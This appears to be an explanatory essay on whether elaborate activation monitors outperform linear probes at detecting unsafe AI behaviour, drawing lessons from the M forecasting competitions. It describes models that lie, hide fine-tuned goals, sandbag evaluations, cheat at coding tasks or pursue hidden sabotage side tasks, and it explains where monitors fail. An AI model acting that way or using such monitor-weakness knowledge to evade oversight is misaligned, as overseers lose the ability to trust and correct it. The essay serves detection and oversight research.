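# When elaborate internal-state monitors beat simple linear probes at detecting unsafe AI behavior

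## What internal-state monitors are and how they are scored

An internal-state monitor is a small program that reads the numbers a language model computes while processing text and turns them into a score for how likely it is that something unsafe is happening. Examples include a lie to a user, a request for help with a cyberattack, or an AI agent sabotaging its own task. Monitors add little cost because the model computes those numbers anyway, whereas having a second model of similar size read every conversation could double the cost. The numbers may also hold traces of something that the model's words leave out. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google already uses such monitors on its Gemini models to catch misuse.

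The simplest monitor, the linear probe, computes one weighted sum. Many papers propose more elaborate monitors, but it is often hard to tell from these papers whether the added complexity helps. One reason is that "better" has several meanings, and a monitor can be better in one sense and worse in another.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the token is represented by a vector called an activation, which contains 4,096 numbers in the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B and 7,168 in Kimi K3. A model with 60 layers that reads 1,000 tokens produces 60,000 activations, so anyone building a monitor has to choose which ones to use.

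Kramár and colleagues read one layer near the middle. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) read six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. A monitor for misuse usually reads the tokens of the user's prompt, and a monitor for lying reads those of the model's answer. To detect lies, researchers can also append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in "Yes." as the model's reply, and read the activations there. Hollinsworth and colleagues often do this twice, once with "Yes." and once with "No.", and subtract one score from the other, which removes any bias that the rest of the conversation adds to both.

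Training a linear probe starts with examples that someone has labelled safe or unsafe. The developer runs the model on each, saves an activation h, and fits a logistic regression:

s = w · h + b

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score s into a probability. Fitting finds the w and b that minimize the average loss, log(1 + e^(−ys)), where y is +1 for unsafe examples and −1 for safe ones. An example with s = 3 has a loss of 0.05 if it is unsafe and 3.05 if it is safe, so confident mistakes add the most to the average. A probe that has learned nothing gives every example s = 0, for a loss of about 0.69. The language model itself does not change.

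Last, the developer chooses a threshold, and the monitor flags anything that scores above it. This choice is separate from training and causes a surprising amount of trouble.

An answer has many tokens but the monitor needs one score, so a pooling rule must combine the tokens' activations or scores into one. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, try the mean, the maximum, the last token and a weighted average. Because the probe is linear, averaging the activations and then scoring the result is the same as scoring each token and then averaging the scores, but with the maximum, the order of pooling and scoring matters.

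Geometrically, w is a direction, and the score measures how far along it an activation lies. This works if the model represents the monitored concept as a direction. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Linear Probes* that the prevailing view is that models represent many high-level concepts this way, but that evidence of exceptions is growing. These exceptions are one reason to try more elaborate monitors.

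### An early deception probe

The standard historical example is the probe from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Its training data are very simple, as *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes them. Each example pairs a plain factual statement with an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. The developers insert the statement as the model's reply instead of letting the model write one. They also leave out the last five tokens, so the text stops at something like "The blue whale is the…", before the sentence has become true or false. A logistic regression on the remaining activations then learns to tell which instruction preceded the reply. Since the reply is the same under both instructions, the probe can only use the instruction's effect on the model's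 internal state.

The probe generalized surprisingly well to the tests, which included realistic scenarios such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on an evaluation. Its AUROC (a ranking score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect) was above 0.96. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary answers, the probe reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive ones.

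Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the probe in *Did you lie?* and could reproduce that last number only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The threshold should be set so that 1% of whole answers score above it, but the code used the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the answers. Correcting this lowered the share caught on a role-playing test set from 96% to 73.2%.

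Natarajan and colleagues applied the same training recipe to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten deception datasets. The mean AUROC was 0.689. AUROC was 0.984 on a dataset whose prompt explicitly tells the model to lie, but 0.374 on one that pressures the model to contradict facts it knows, meaning that the probe tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The model and some of the tests were new, so this is not quite a failed replication. But probes trained directly on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained information that the probe trained with the original recipe often missed.

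Developers have since trained much larger probes on much more data. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Their largest probe for Qwen3.5-397B has 7.3 million parameters, compared with about 4,100 for a linear probe on one layer. Performance was still improving when they had used all their data.

These scores depend on the labels, which are unreliable for deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that calling an answer strategically deceptive is a claim about what the model believes and wants. If developers fine-tune a model to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice, it may be trying to mislead Alice, or it may only have learned an automatic response to her name. A model playing a dishonest character is similarly ambiguous. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid some of this ambiguity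 by labelling only statements that contradict a fact established earlier in the same conversation. These labels are much more reliable, but they leave out deception that uses only true statements.

### What elaborate monitors add

It helps to sort elaborate monitors by what they add to the linear probe.

Some monitors use a curved decision boundary. A linear probe divides the space of activations with a flat surface, which can't separate some patterns. Suppose cases are unsafe when two numbers in the activation have the same sign, and safe when the signs differ. No weighted sum of the two numbers separates these cases, but their product does, since it is positive exactly when the signs match. Oldfield and colleagues' classifier starts from a linear probe and adds products of pairs of numbers, then of triples, and so on. A small neural network, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron),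 can also curve the boundary. Oldfield and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 10% over linear probes for particular categories of harmful prompt on certain models, though typical gains are smaller.

Other monitors add learned pooling. An attention probe, for instance, learns a second set of weights that determine how much each token counts, so one incriminating sentence can still raise the score of a long, otherwise harmless document.

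A monitor can also read several layers at once. Training a probe on each layer and averaging the scores takes little compute. Hollinsworth and colleagues also built an "axial" probe, a small transformer that combines information across layers and tokens, and a covariance probe, which measures which internal features vary together over an answer. On most of the larger models they studied, these two probes and the simpler ones scored within 0.05 AUROC of each other at detecting sabotage. Kimi K3 was the exception, for reasons that seem to be unknown. Both complicated probes scored 0.98 on it, compared with 0.89 for the averaged linear probes and 0.94 for the averaged MLPs.

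Dynamical features are measurements of how activations change from layer to layer or from token to token, such as how far the vector moves at each step. Mean pooling throws this away. Shuffle the token activations and a mean-pooled probe returns the same score. (So does the covariance probe, for all its machinery.)

Finally, a probe can read sparse features instead of the activation itself. A sparse autoencoder represents an activation as a small number of active features from a large learned dictionary. For Gemma 2 9B, Tyagi and Heimersheim use one with 16,384 features, about 400 of them active at a time. They keep the 1,024 features whose average values differ most between unsafe and safe examples and train an ordinary linear probe on those. The hypothesis is that only a small number of features matter for any given concept.

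A monitor can use any combination of these additions. The axial probe has a curved boundary, learned pooling and several layers, so a good result for it does not show which of them helped.

The main alternative to all of these is a text monitor, which uses only words and actions. In the Gemini work, a language model with a fixed prompt takes the user's text and returns a verdict. Cooney and colleagues have a model read the whole transcript, including the written reasoning, and rate from 0 to 10 how confident it is that the other model lied. Large language models have general knowledge that a probe lacks, and Kramár and colleagues think this makes them more robust on unfamiliar kinds of data. But a text monitor can't distinguish between two identical texts. Hollinsworth and colleagues took two models trained to have different hidden goals and had both deny the same goal, so only one was lying.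 With the written reasoning removed, nothing in the transcript shows which one. The axial probe distinguished the lie from the true denial with an AUROC of 0.995.

### Scoring a monitor

Suppose two monitors score the same ten cases, four of them unsafe.

| Case | Truth | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsafe | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 2 | unsafe | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 3 | unsafe | 0.80 | 0.88 |
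| 4 | unsafe | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 5 | safe | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 6 | safe | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 7 | safe | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 8 | safe | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 9 | safe | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | safe | 0.10 | 0.10 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. The four unsafe and six safe cases form 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. Under monitor A, each unsafe case outscores every safe case except case 5, which makes 20 correct pairs and an AUROC of 20/24, or 0.83. Monitor B ranks the cases less well, with an AUROC of 18/24, or 0.75, because cases 1 to 3 outscore all six safe cases but case 4 outscores none.

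Recall is the share of unsafe cases that a monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe cases that it flags. At a threshold of 0.7, Monitor A flags cases 1 to 5, so its recall is 4/4 and its false-positive rate is 1/6, about 17%. At the same threshold, Monitor B flags cases 1 to 3, so its recall is 3/4 and its false-positive rate is zero.

A 17% false-positive rate is far too high if every false alarm interrupts a paying customer. Eliminating monitor A's false alarms requires a threshold of 0.95, at which it catches no unsafe cases, while monitor B can still catch three out of four without a false alarm. AUROC takes in every possible threshold, including ones nobody would use, so many papers also report recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

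This happens with real monitors too. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examines 139 lies that Llama-3.3-70B told in reply to questions about hazardous knowledge. In 125 of them, the model denied knowing an answer that earlier checks had shown it knew. A linear probe at the model's middle layer ranked the lies well, scoring them higher than most of the honest answers in the same dataset. But it caught none of them at a threshold set on different data, which flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. The choice of layer can also matter a lot, since a probe trained the same way at layer 20 had an AUROC of 0.12. Even the middle-layer probe's ranking is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that only checks whether the reply denies knowledge reaches an AUROC of 0.916.

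### What "beat" can mean

A claim that one monitor beats another could be about ranking or about how much each catches at a fixed false-positive rate, and these measures can give very different impressions of the same experiment. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on SHADE-Arena, a set of environments where an agent pursues a hidden side task alongside its official one. On ranking, their best AUROC was 0.987, close to the 0.977 of the strongest text monitor that saw only the agent's actions. But at a 1% false-positive rate on Qwen3.5-397B, the covariance probe flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a text monitor running on Kimi K3. Each threshold came from the test data, however, which a deployed monitor would not have.

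The ranking of two monitors can also reverse on new kinds of data. Cooney and colleagues compared the Goldowsky-Dill probe with one of their own, which reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to "did you lie?". They used balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of safe cases left unflagged, where guessing scores 0.5. When prompts told models to lie, the older probe had the higher median, 0.85 against 0.81. On models fine-tuned to hide a behaviour and deny it, the older probe fell to 0.52 and the newer one to 0.65. But both had an AUROC of 0.75 on the fine-tuned models, so much of the gap in balanced accuracy probably came from where the thresholds were set.

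A monitor can also beat another by matching its accuracy at a much lower cost. Kramár and colleagues' best probes had error rates comparable to those of Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A company that has to check every request would choose the probe even if it were slightly less accurate.

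## What forecasting competitions found about simple and complex methods

Forecasting researchers have argued since the 1970s about whether complicated methods beat simple ones, and they have run large public contests to find out. The best known are the M competitions, which Spyros Makridakis began in 1982. There is much less evidence of this kind about monitors, so the contests are a useful guide to when added complexity helps.

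Organizers collect many time series, such as the monthly sales of a product, and hide the last part of each one. In the third and fourth competitions, they hid the last 18 months of each monthly series. Entrants use the earlier data to forecast the hidden part. The organizers then score every entry by the same rule, alongside published benchmarks that anyone can run.

A weak benchmark, Naive 2, repeats the last value with an adjustment for the season. A stronger one, Comb, averages three versions of exponential smoothing, which keeps an estimate of the current level and moves it part of the way towards each new observation:

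new level = old level + α × (observation − old level)

With α at 0.3, an old level of 100 and a new observation of 110 give a new level of 103. One version uses that level as its forecast, another adds a trend, and a third adds a trend that fades out.

### Simple methods hold their own

The argument started with a 1979 study in which Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared forecasting methods on 111 time series. Statisticians then favoured the Box-Jenkins approach, or ARIMA, which predicts each value from a weighted sum of earlier values and earlier errors. Makridakis and Petropoulos (2020) recall in *The M4 competition* that Naive 2 was on average 1.4% more accurate than Box-Jenkins, and basic exponential smoothing was 2.61% more accurate.

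Many statisticians did not believe the 1979 results. Hyndman, in *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*, quotes the discussion at the Royal Statistical Society, where Chris Chatfield suggested that Makridakis and Hibon were "more at home with simple procedures than with Box-Jenkins". They responded by holding a contest on 1,001 series that anyone could enter, so that experts could run their own methods. It largely confirmed the earlier results.

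The third competition, M3, had 3,003 series. Its main score was a percentage error called sMAPE, which averages 2|actual − forecast| / (|actual| + |forecast|). A new method called Theta had the lowest error, at 13.0%. Box-Jenkins scored 14.0%, the only neural network 14.1% and Naive 2 15.5%. Theta's original description was complicated, but the method later turned out to be equivalent to averaging a straight-line trend with a form of exponential smoothing. Hyndman is less sure that M3 showed an advantage for simple methods, because a commercial program that chose between exponential smoothing and ARIMA models also did extremely well.

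By 2018 there were hundreds of papers proposing machine-learning methods for forecasting, and many of them had no simple baseline. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, started their comparison after failing to get the information they needed to replicate a paper on predicting stock prices. They took 1,045 monthly series from M3, held back the last 18 months of each, and compared eight statistical methods with ten machine-learning ones. Here are some of their results for forecasts one month ahead:

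| Method | Error on the data used for fitting (%) | Forecast error, sMAPE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 2.30 | 7.12 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 2.59 | 7.19 |
| Bayesian neural network | 2.11 | 8.17 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 2.11 | 8.39 |
| Naive 2 | 3.66 | 8.58 |
| Radial basis function network | 1.66 | 9.57 |
| Regression tree | 1.74 | 10.28 |
| LSTM (a recurrent neural network) | 1.84 | 11.67 |

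The methods that fitted the past data best were among the worst at predicting the future. This is overfitting, where a flexible method learns the noise in its training data as if it were a pattern. The networks had a fair chance, since Makridakis and colleagues chose the data preparation that gave one of them, the multilayer perceptron, its best score on the held-out months.

Still, the size of the gap depends on the measure. Over all 18 months, the best neural network had an sMAPE of 12.09%, against 11.26% for basic exponential smoothing. On a second measure, MASE, which divides a method's error by that of a naive forecast on the training data, the network had the lower error, 0.93 against 0.97. Theta and ARIMA beat the network on both measures. Each network also had very little data to learn from, because it trained on a single series of at most 126 months.

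### Complex methods start to win

M4, held in 2018, used 100,000 time series. *The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical methods. All six pure machine-learning entries did worse than Comb, and only one beat Naive 2. But the winner, built by Slawek Smyl of Uber, was a complex hybrid of exponential smoothing and a recurrent neural network, and its sMAPE was 9.4% lower than Comb's. The second-place method was a weighted average of seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method, and another machine-learning algorithm chose the weights.

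Two years later, machine learning won outright. Entrants in the M5 competition forecast 28 days of daily sales at Walmart for 3,049 products in ten stores, and for totals such as all food sales in Texas, which made 42,840 series altogether. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, report that the winning entry had 22.4% less error than the best benchmark, which applied automatic exponential smoothing to each product in each store and added up the forecasts to get the totals. The winner, an undergraduate with little forecasting experience, used LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees to make a prediction.

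Most entrants did much worse. Of 5,507 teams, only 415 (7.5%) beat the best benchmark, and more than half did worse than repeating the last value. Most teams submitted only once, and the organizers don't know what methods most of them used, so the other 92.5% can't all be counted as failures of complex methods. The results do show that a good simple benchmark is hard to beat, even for people trying to win a prize.

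The gains were also uneven. The top 50 teams beat the benchmark by an average of 40% on Walmart's total sales but by only about 3% on individual products, which were noisier. M5's scoring rule gave more weight to products that brought in more money. When the organizers instead counted every series equally, by averaging each method's rank across all the series, the winner came 13th among the top 50 and the runner-up fell below the benchmark.

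M6 moved to financial markets, where there may be almost nothing to learn. In each of 12 rounds during 2022 and early 2023, teams predicted which fifth of the ranking each of 100 stocks and funds would land in over the next four weeks. The benchmark gave every asset a 20% chance of landing in each fifth. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) found that 38 of the 163 initial teams (23.3%) beat the benchmark over the whole contest, and only three beat it in every round. Some of the others made little effort, as 39 teams submitted once and never updated their forecasts.

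### The case for complex methods

Defenders of complex methods can argue that the early contests gave those methods too little data. M3's longest series had 126 observations, and its series were largely unrelated. By the final round, M5 entrants had up to 1,941 days of history for each of 30,490 product-store combinations, all from one company and covering the same period. A single model could learn from thousands of products how sales change before a holiday, then apply that to a product with little history. Forecasters call this cross-learning, and essentially all of M5's top 50 teams used it.

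M5's entrants also had prices, promotions and a calendar of events, which the best benchmark did not use. This accounts for some of the winner's advantage. Among the benchmarks, adding promotions and events to one form of exponential smoothing reduced its error by about 6%. The winner also averaged six models for every series. The contest results therefore don't show how much of the 22.4% gain came from extra information, cross-learning, a non-linear model or averaging, and the axial probe's results have the same problem.

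Better methods seem to carry over to other data. *Forecasting in social settings* (Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, 2020) tested M4's second-place method on the M1 and M3 data. It beat the older methods on every measure for M1 and on two of three for M3. However, a simple average of automatic exponential smoothing and automatic ARIMA was almost as good on MASE, and was faster and easier to compute.

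ARIMA is one complex method that improved. It did badly in 1979 but has become a standard benchmark, mainly because software can now choose its settings automatically, with a penalty for each extra parameter.

The newest complex methods are foundation models, large neural networks trained on huge collections of time series and applied to new ones without further training. Their record against classical methods is mixed. In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) tested Google's TimesFM-3, a 330-million-parameter model released in August 2026. They generated 7,200 artificial series from nine known processes at four lengths, so the model could not have seen them before. TimesFM-3 had the lowest average error in 16 of the 36 combinations of process and length, and a classical method did in the other 20.

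TimesFM-3's main strength was that it never failed badly. In its worst setting, its error was 1.31 times that of the best method, while every classical method had a setting where its error was at least 2.2 times the best. Automatic ARIMA failed worst with only two years of monthly data, which is too little for it to fit a seasonal pattern. With four or more years, it was 21–24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on data from a seasonal ARIMA process. TimesFM-3 also lost its worst-case advantage when forecasting more than two years ahead.

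On real data, TimesFM-3 and simple statistical methods had similar accuracy. Ebrahim and colleagues scored methods on 1,000 monthly M4 series relative to Naive 2, which gets 1.0, and lower scores are better. TimesFM-3 scored 0.862, and an equal-weight average of Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA scored 0.868. Four of the original 2018 entries beat both, with scores from 0.831 to 0.849. On 101 economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after the documented end of TimesFM-3's training data, automatic ARIMA had the lowest average error, but the differences between automatic ARIMA, the equal-weight average and TimesFM-3 were too small to be statistically reliable.

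Reports of larger wins often rest on comparisons with weaker baselines. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) found that most foundation models predicted activity in business processes better than both of its baselines, which were repeating the last season and XGBoost, a tree-based program similar to LightGBM. XGBoost was a weak baseline, since repeating the last season had a lower mean absolute error on all four datasets. The baselines also didn't include a combination of statistical methods.

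Old test data is another problem for these models. Ebrahim and colleagues cite Meyer and colleagues, who counted 401 datasets that researchers had used to evaluate foundation models. Only about 6% of them had never appeared in any model's training data.

### Criticisms of the contests

Critics have objected to almost every part of the design, and the organizers have changed a good deal in response. Nikolopoulos, Thomakos and colleagues (2020) complained in *On the M4.0 forecasting competition* that M4 was a one-off test on anonymous series, whereas real forecasters know what they are forecasting and update their forecasts regularly. They also noted that the contests had always left out products that sell only occasionally, such as spare parts. M5 included many such products, and M6 used named assets and repeated rounds.

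The scoring rules have flaws too. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, show that sMAPE penalises a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. If the true value is 100, a forecast of 90 has an error of 10.5% and a forecast of 110 has an error of 9.5%. They also found that the ranking of methods could change between subsamples, and that scores were not noticeably steadier with M4's 23,000 yearly series than with M3's 645.

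In *M4 Forecasting Competition*, Hyndman regretted that M4 had no public leaderboard, since feedback during a contest tends to produce better entries. M5 had one for the first three months, which scored forecasts for a separate 28-day period before the final test. However, of the 672 teams that submitted at least one set of forecasts that would have beaten the best benchmark, only 415 chose such a set as their final entry. The organizers suspect that misleading validation scores led the other teams to choose worse sets.

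A forecasting contest only provides evidence about its own kind of data, and this objection has no complete answer. M5's organizers concede that it applies to their contest, which used retail sales data. Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021) propose a forecasting "athlon" of several different challenges, which would at least show whether the same methods win more than one.

### Lessons for monitors

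These results depend heavily on the baseline. In M5, 48.4% of teams beat a naive forecast, but only 7.5% beat well-tuned exponential smoothing. Nikolopoulos and colleagues want journals to reject any new method that can't at least match a list of methods that need little computation, including Theta, ARIMA and simple averages. For monitors, the equivalent of a naive forecast is something like the rule that only checks whether a reply denies knowledge, which did well on the lies that Al Zami and colleagues tested. The equivalent of well-tuned exponential smoothing is a linear probe whose developer has carefully chosen the layer, the pooling rule and the training data.

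A close fit to the training data is weak evidence of good performance on new data, for linear probes as well as forecasting methods. "Simple" means something different in the two fields, since basic exponential smoothing has one main parameter to fit and a linear probe has thousands of weights. When there are fewer training examples than weights, a probe can usually separate the safe examples from the unsafe ones perfectly, even if the labels are random. ARIMA's accuracy recovered once it had a penalty for complexity, and a probe also needs one, usually on large weights.

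Combining several decent methods is the most dependable way to improve on any one of them, because their errors partly cancel. Elaborate weighting seems to add little. M5's top three all used equal weights. In M4, an entry that took the median of four statistical methods came sixth, and on Ebrahim and colleagues' sample it scored 0.858, close to the winning hybrid's 0.848. Castle and colleagues advise averaging methods that are not "poisonous". Theta was poisonous in some of the 2026 simulations, where it failed badly on series whose seasonal pattern drifts, and the average that included it did worse overall than automatic ARIMA alone. This suggests comparing an elaborate monitor with an average of several simple probes as well as with a single probe.

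### Where the analogy breaks down

The contests are much better evidence about how to test monitors than about which monitor will perform best. One reason is that M5's statistical benchmarks fitted each series separately, while the winners learned from all the series together. A linear probe already learns from all its training examples together, so it has the advantage that those benchmarks lacked. More data may still favour elaborate monitors, as it did for Hollinsworth and colleagues' largest probe, but M5 is only weak evidence that it will.

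Unsafe behaviour is also rare, which makes some measures misleading and scores noisy. In Ebrahim and colleagues' simulation of products that seldom sell, about 70% of the values were zero, and always forecasting zero had the lowest MASE of any method, even though a shop relying on that forecast would never restock. Similarly, if only one request in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate. Scores are noisy because a monitor's test set may have only 50 unsafe cases, so catching one more raises recall by two percentage points, whereas M4 could average over 100,000 series.

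The thing being measured also changes more in monitoring than in forecasting. Someone forecasting Walmart's sales will be predicting the same quantity next year, but a company may replace its language model several times a year, and a probe's weights only make sense for the model it was trained on. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos think simple forecasting methods suffer less when patterns change. That advantage may not extend to linear probes, because a model update can change the direction that represents a concept, and then even the simplest probe fails.

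People also react to misuse monitors, since a user whose request is blocked can reword it and try again. In most M competitions, forecasts could not affect the outcome. Makridakis and colleagues' 2018 comparison treats investment and strategy as separate areas where predictions can change the future, and misuse monitoring belongs with them. M6, the investment contest, is therefore the closest comparison, and it was the one where hardly anyone beat the benchmark consistently. But even M6's teams did not face an opponent trying to make their particular method fail.

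The organizers of the M competitions held the answers, and Walmart's actual sales were known after four weeks. Developers of monitors usually choose their own test data and can look at the results before deciding what to report, so they can easily pick a flattering comparison without meaning to. An outside organizer could hold back a test set for monitors, but would still have to decide which answers count as deceptive, and in many of the cases that Smith and colleagues describe, waiting would not settle this.

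## Build the simple baselines first

Anyone proposing an elaborate monitor should first build the best linear probe they can, and then a few detectors that don't use probes. The linear probe shows whether the monitor's added complexity helps, and the other detectors show whether reading activations helps. In several recent studies, one of these simple methods did about as well as the elaborate monitor.

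### A strong linear probe

The choice of training examples probably matters most. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 linear probes for deception on Gemma 2 9B. They varied the pair of honest and dishonest instructions in the training examples, the factual statements that followed, the layer, and the tokens the probe read. In an analysis of variance, the instructions accounted for an estimated 70.6% of the variance in the probes' AUROC, the layer for 2.7%, the statements for 2.5% and the tokens for 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

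These percentages depend on which options the researchers tried. They wrote 57 pairs of instructions, on topics from white lies to forgery, but tried only three layers. The choice of layer might have mattered more if they had tried a wider range. Still, the choice of instructions made a big difference. On the dataset where the original recipe scored 0.374, a probe trained on instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697.

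That probe was the best of many, chosen using the test scores. Choosing the best probe for each of the ten datasets this way gave a mean of 0.797, while a single probe chosen on separate validation data averaged 0.721, not far above the original recipe's 0.689. All of these probes are linear, so if a paper trains its elaborate monitor on better examples than its linear baseline, the gain may come entirely from the examples rather than the architecture.

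The next step is to split the labelled examples into a training set for fitting the weights, a validation set for making choices, and a test set for the final score. Related examples have to stay in the same set. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) sampled five answers to each factual question and kept all the answers to a question on the same side of the split. Otherwise a probe could do well by memorizing which questions the model gets wrong.

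The next step is to choose the layer. Tillman and Mossing found that a layer about 75% of the way through GPT-4o worked best, but the best layer depends on the task. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) found that layers 30 and 31 were best for detecting errors in maths, and layers 14 to 16 for errors in history and counting. Picking the layer with the highest test score inflates the result, because the highest of thirty noisy scores is usually high partly by luck. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids this with nested cross-validation, which sets aside part of the data for testing, chooses the layer using only the rest, and repeats this with different parts set aside.

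The developer also has to set the strength of the penalty on large weights. With the usual penalty, fitting finds the w and b that minimize

½‖w‖² + C × (sum of the losses on the training examples)

so a small C means a strong penalty. Tillman and Mossing got the best results with C at 0.001, a thousandth of the default in the software they used. The best value depends on the scale of the activations and the number of examples, so a developer should try several values, each ten times the last. A baseline left at the default may be badly overfitted.

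Pooling needs the same treatment. Tillman and Mossing got better results from reading the last token than from taking the mean or maximum over all tokens. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) scored each run of an AI agent by its most abnormal step, and this rule was best or tied for best on only 3 of 13 datasets. On one set of maths problems it scored 0.631, compared with 0.669 for a text baseline, and using the last step instead would have matched the baseline. Naagarajan and Streif kept the original rule because they had committed to it in advance. A developer with validation data can try all of these pooling rules.

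Averaging probes from several layers is also worthwhile. Hollinsworth and colleagues leave out any probe whose training loss stays above 0.6, which is not much better than guessing.

Choosing which probes to combine can go wrong if the validation data are too easy. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 88 linear probes on different layers and tokens to catch coding agents that cheat, then used cross-validation to choose how many to combine. Every option scored between 0.998 and 0.999 in cross-validation, and combining all 88 scored highest by less than 0.0001. On the test problems, the combination of all 88 scored 0.974, while smaller combinations scored between 0.985 and 0.989.

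### Asking a question before reading the activation

The last step is to append a question, as is often done in lie detection. Tillman and Mossing call this prompted probing and use it for other behaviors too. For violence, the developer adds "Does the passage contain violence?" after the text, with an instruction to answer Yes or No. The probe reads the activation just before the answer would begin, so the developer doesn't need to fill in a reply. Tillman and Mossing suspect that the question makes the model gather the relevant information from the whole text into that position.

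In tests on harassment, violence, wrong answers to obscure questions, and the sentiment of film reviews, prompted probes beat ordinary last-token probes, especially when there were few training examples. They also did at least as well as ordinary probes when the test data differed from the training data in language or format.

The wording of the question can affect a probe's performance. On Qwen3.5-2B, changing the question moved the AUROC of one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes by as much as 0.33, but on Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more, it moved the AUROC by at most 0.06.

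Asking a question also takes extra computation. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, probes that used a question added 31 to 33 milliseconds per run, while linear probes on activations the agent had already computed added less than 4. A developer with many categories to check can save time by putting the question after the text, because the model then processes the text once and reuses that work for every question. Tillman and Mossing found that also mentioning the category before the text helped only slightly.

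They also warn that the question could prompt a deceptive model to hide its deception. An ordinary probe adds no text, so it can't cause this.

### Baselines that aren't probes

If one of these baselines matches a probe, there is a simpler explanation for the probe's success.

| Baseline | What it uses | The simpler explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | How common each label is | Most examples have the same label |
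| Word counts | The words in the text | Unsafe examples use different words |
| Length and structure | Tokens, steps, tool errors | Unsafe examples are longer or shorter |
| Answer probabilities | How likely the model is to say "Yes" when asked | The model would have admitted it |
| Prompted language model | The text and a question about it | A careful reader could have noticed |

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applies a strict version of this test. A probe counts as evidence of internal information only if it beats both a majority-class baseline and a classifier trained on the question text, and the paper reports the probe's margin over the stronger baseline.

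The standard way to count words is TF-IDF, which gives each word in a text the weight

(times the word appears) × log(number of texts ÷ number of texts containing the word)

A word that appears twice in a prompt, but in only 10 of 10,000 prompts, gets a weight of 2 × log(1,000), or about 13.8. A word that appears in every prompt gets zero. A logistic regression on these weights takes minutes to build and does not use word order, except within any short phrases the developer chooses to count.

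A word-counting baseline can be hard to beat. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei et al., 2025) tested probes that flag harmful prompts. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but a similar classifier that counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so either method could succeed by recognizing a dataset's style.

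Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the probes relied on wording, because two methods can reach the same accuracy in different ways. Wang and colleagues therefore rewrote the harmful prompts to remove only the harm, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts.

The gap between word counts and probes varies with the model and the behavior. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) studied answers that tell users what they want to hear. Word counts came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the probe on Gemma 3 12B, and within 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama 3.1 8B. *The Point of No Return* (2026) tried to find the sentence in a model's reasoning where the model commits to deceiving. Word counts performed close to chance on this task, while activations carried a useful signal.

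Answer length is an even simpler baseline. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that it often predicted hallucinations as well as sophisticated detectors did, because hallucinated answers tend to be longer.

The answer-probability baseline appends the same question as prompted probing, but uses log p(Yes) − log p(No) as the score instead of a probe's output. It needs no labels and adds essentially no computation if a prompted probe is already running. Tillman and Mossing found that it performed well when labels were scarce, but that probes did better with enough training data, most clearly at detecting wrong answers to factual questions. Adding solved examples to the prompt didn't help. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests on models trained to hide a goal, this baseline's median AUROC was about the same as the axial probe's.

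A prompted language model is the easiest baseline for developers to underrate, because its performance depends so much on the prompt. Tillman and Mossing say their prompting results are probably pessimistic, because they put little work into the prompts and didn't let the model reason before answering.

### Agents that give up quietly

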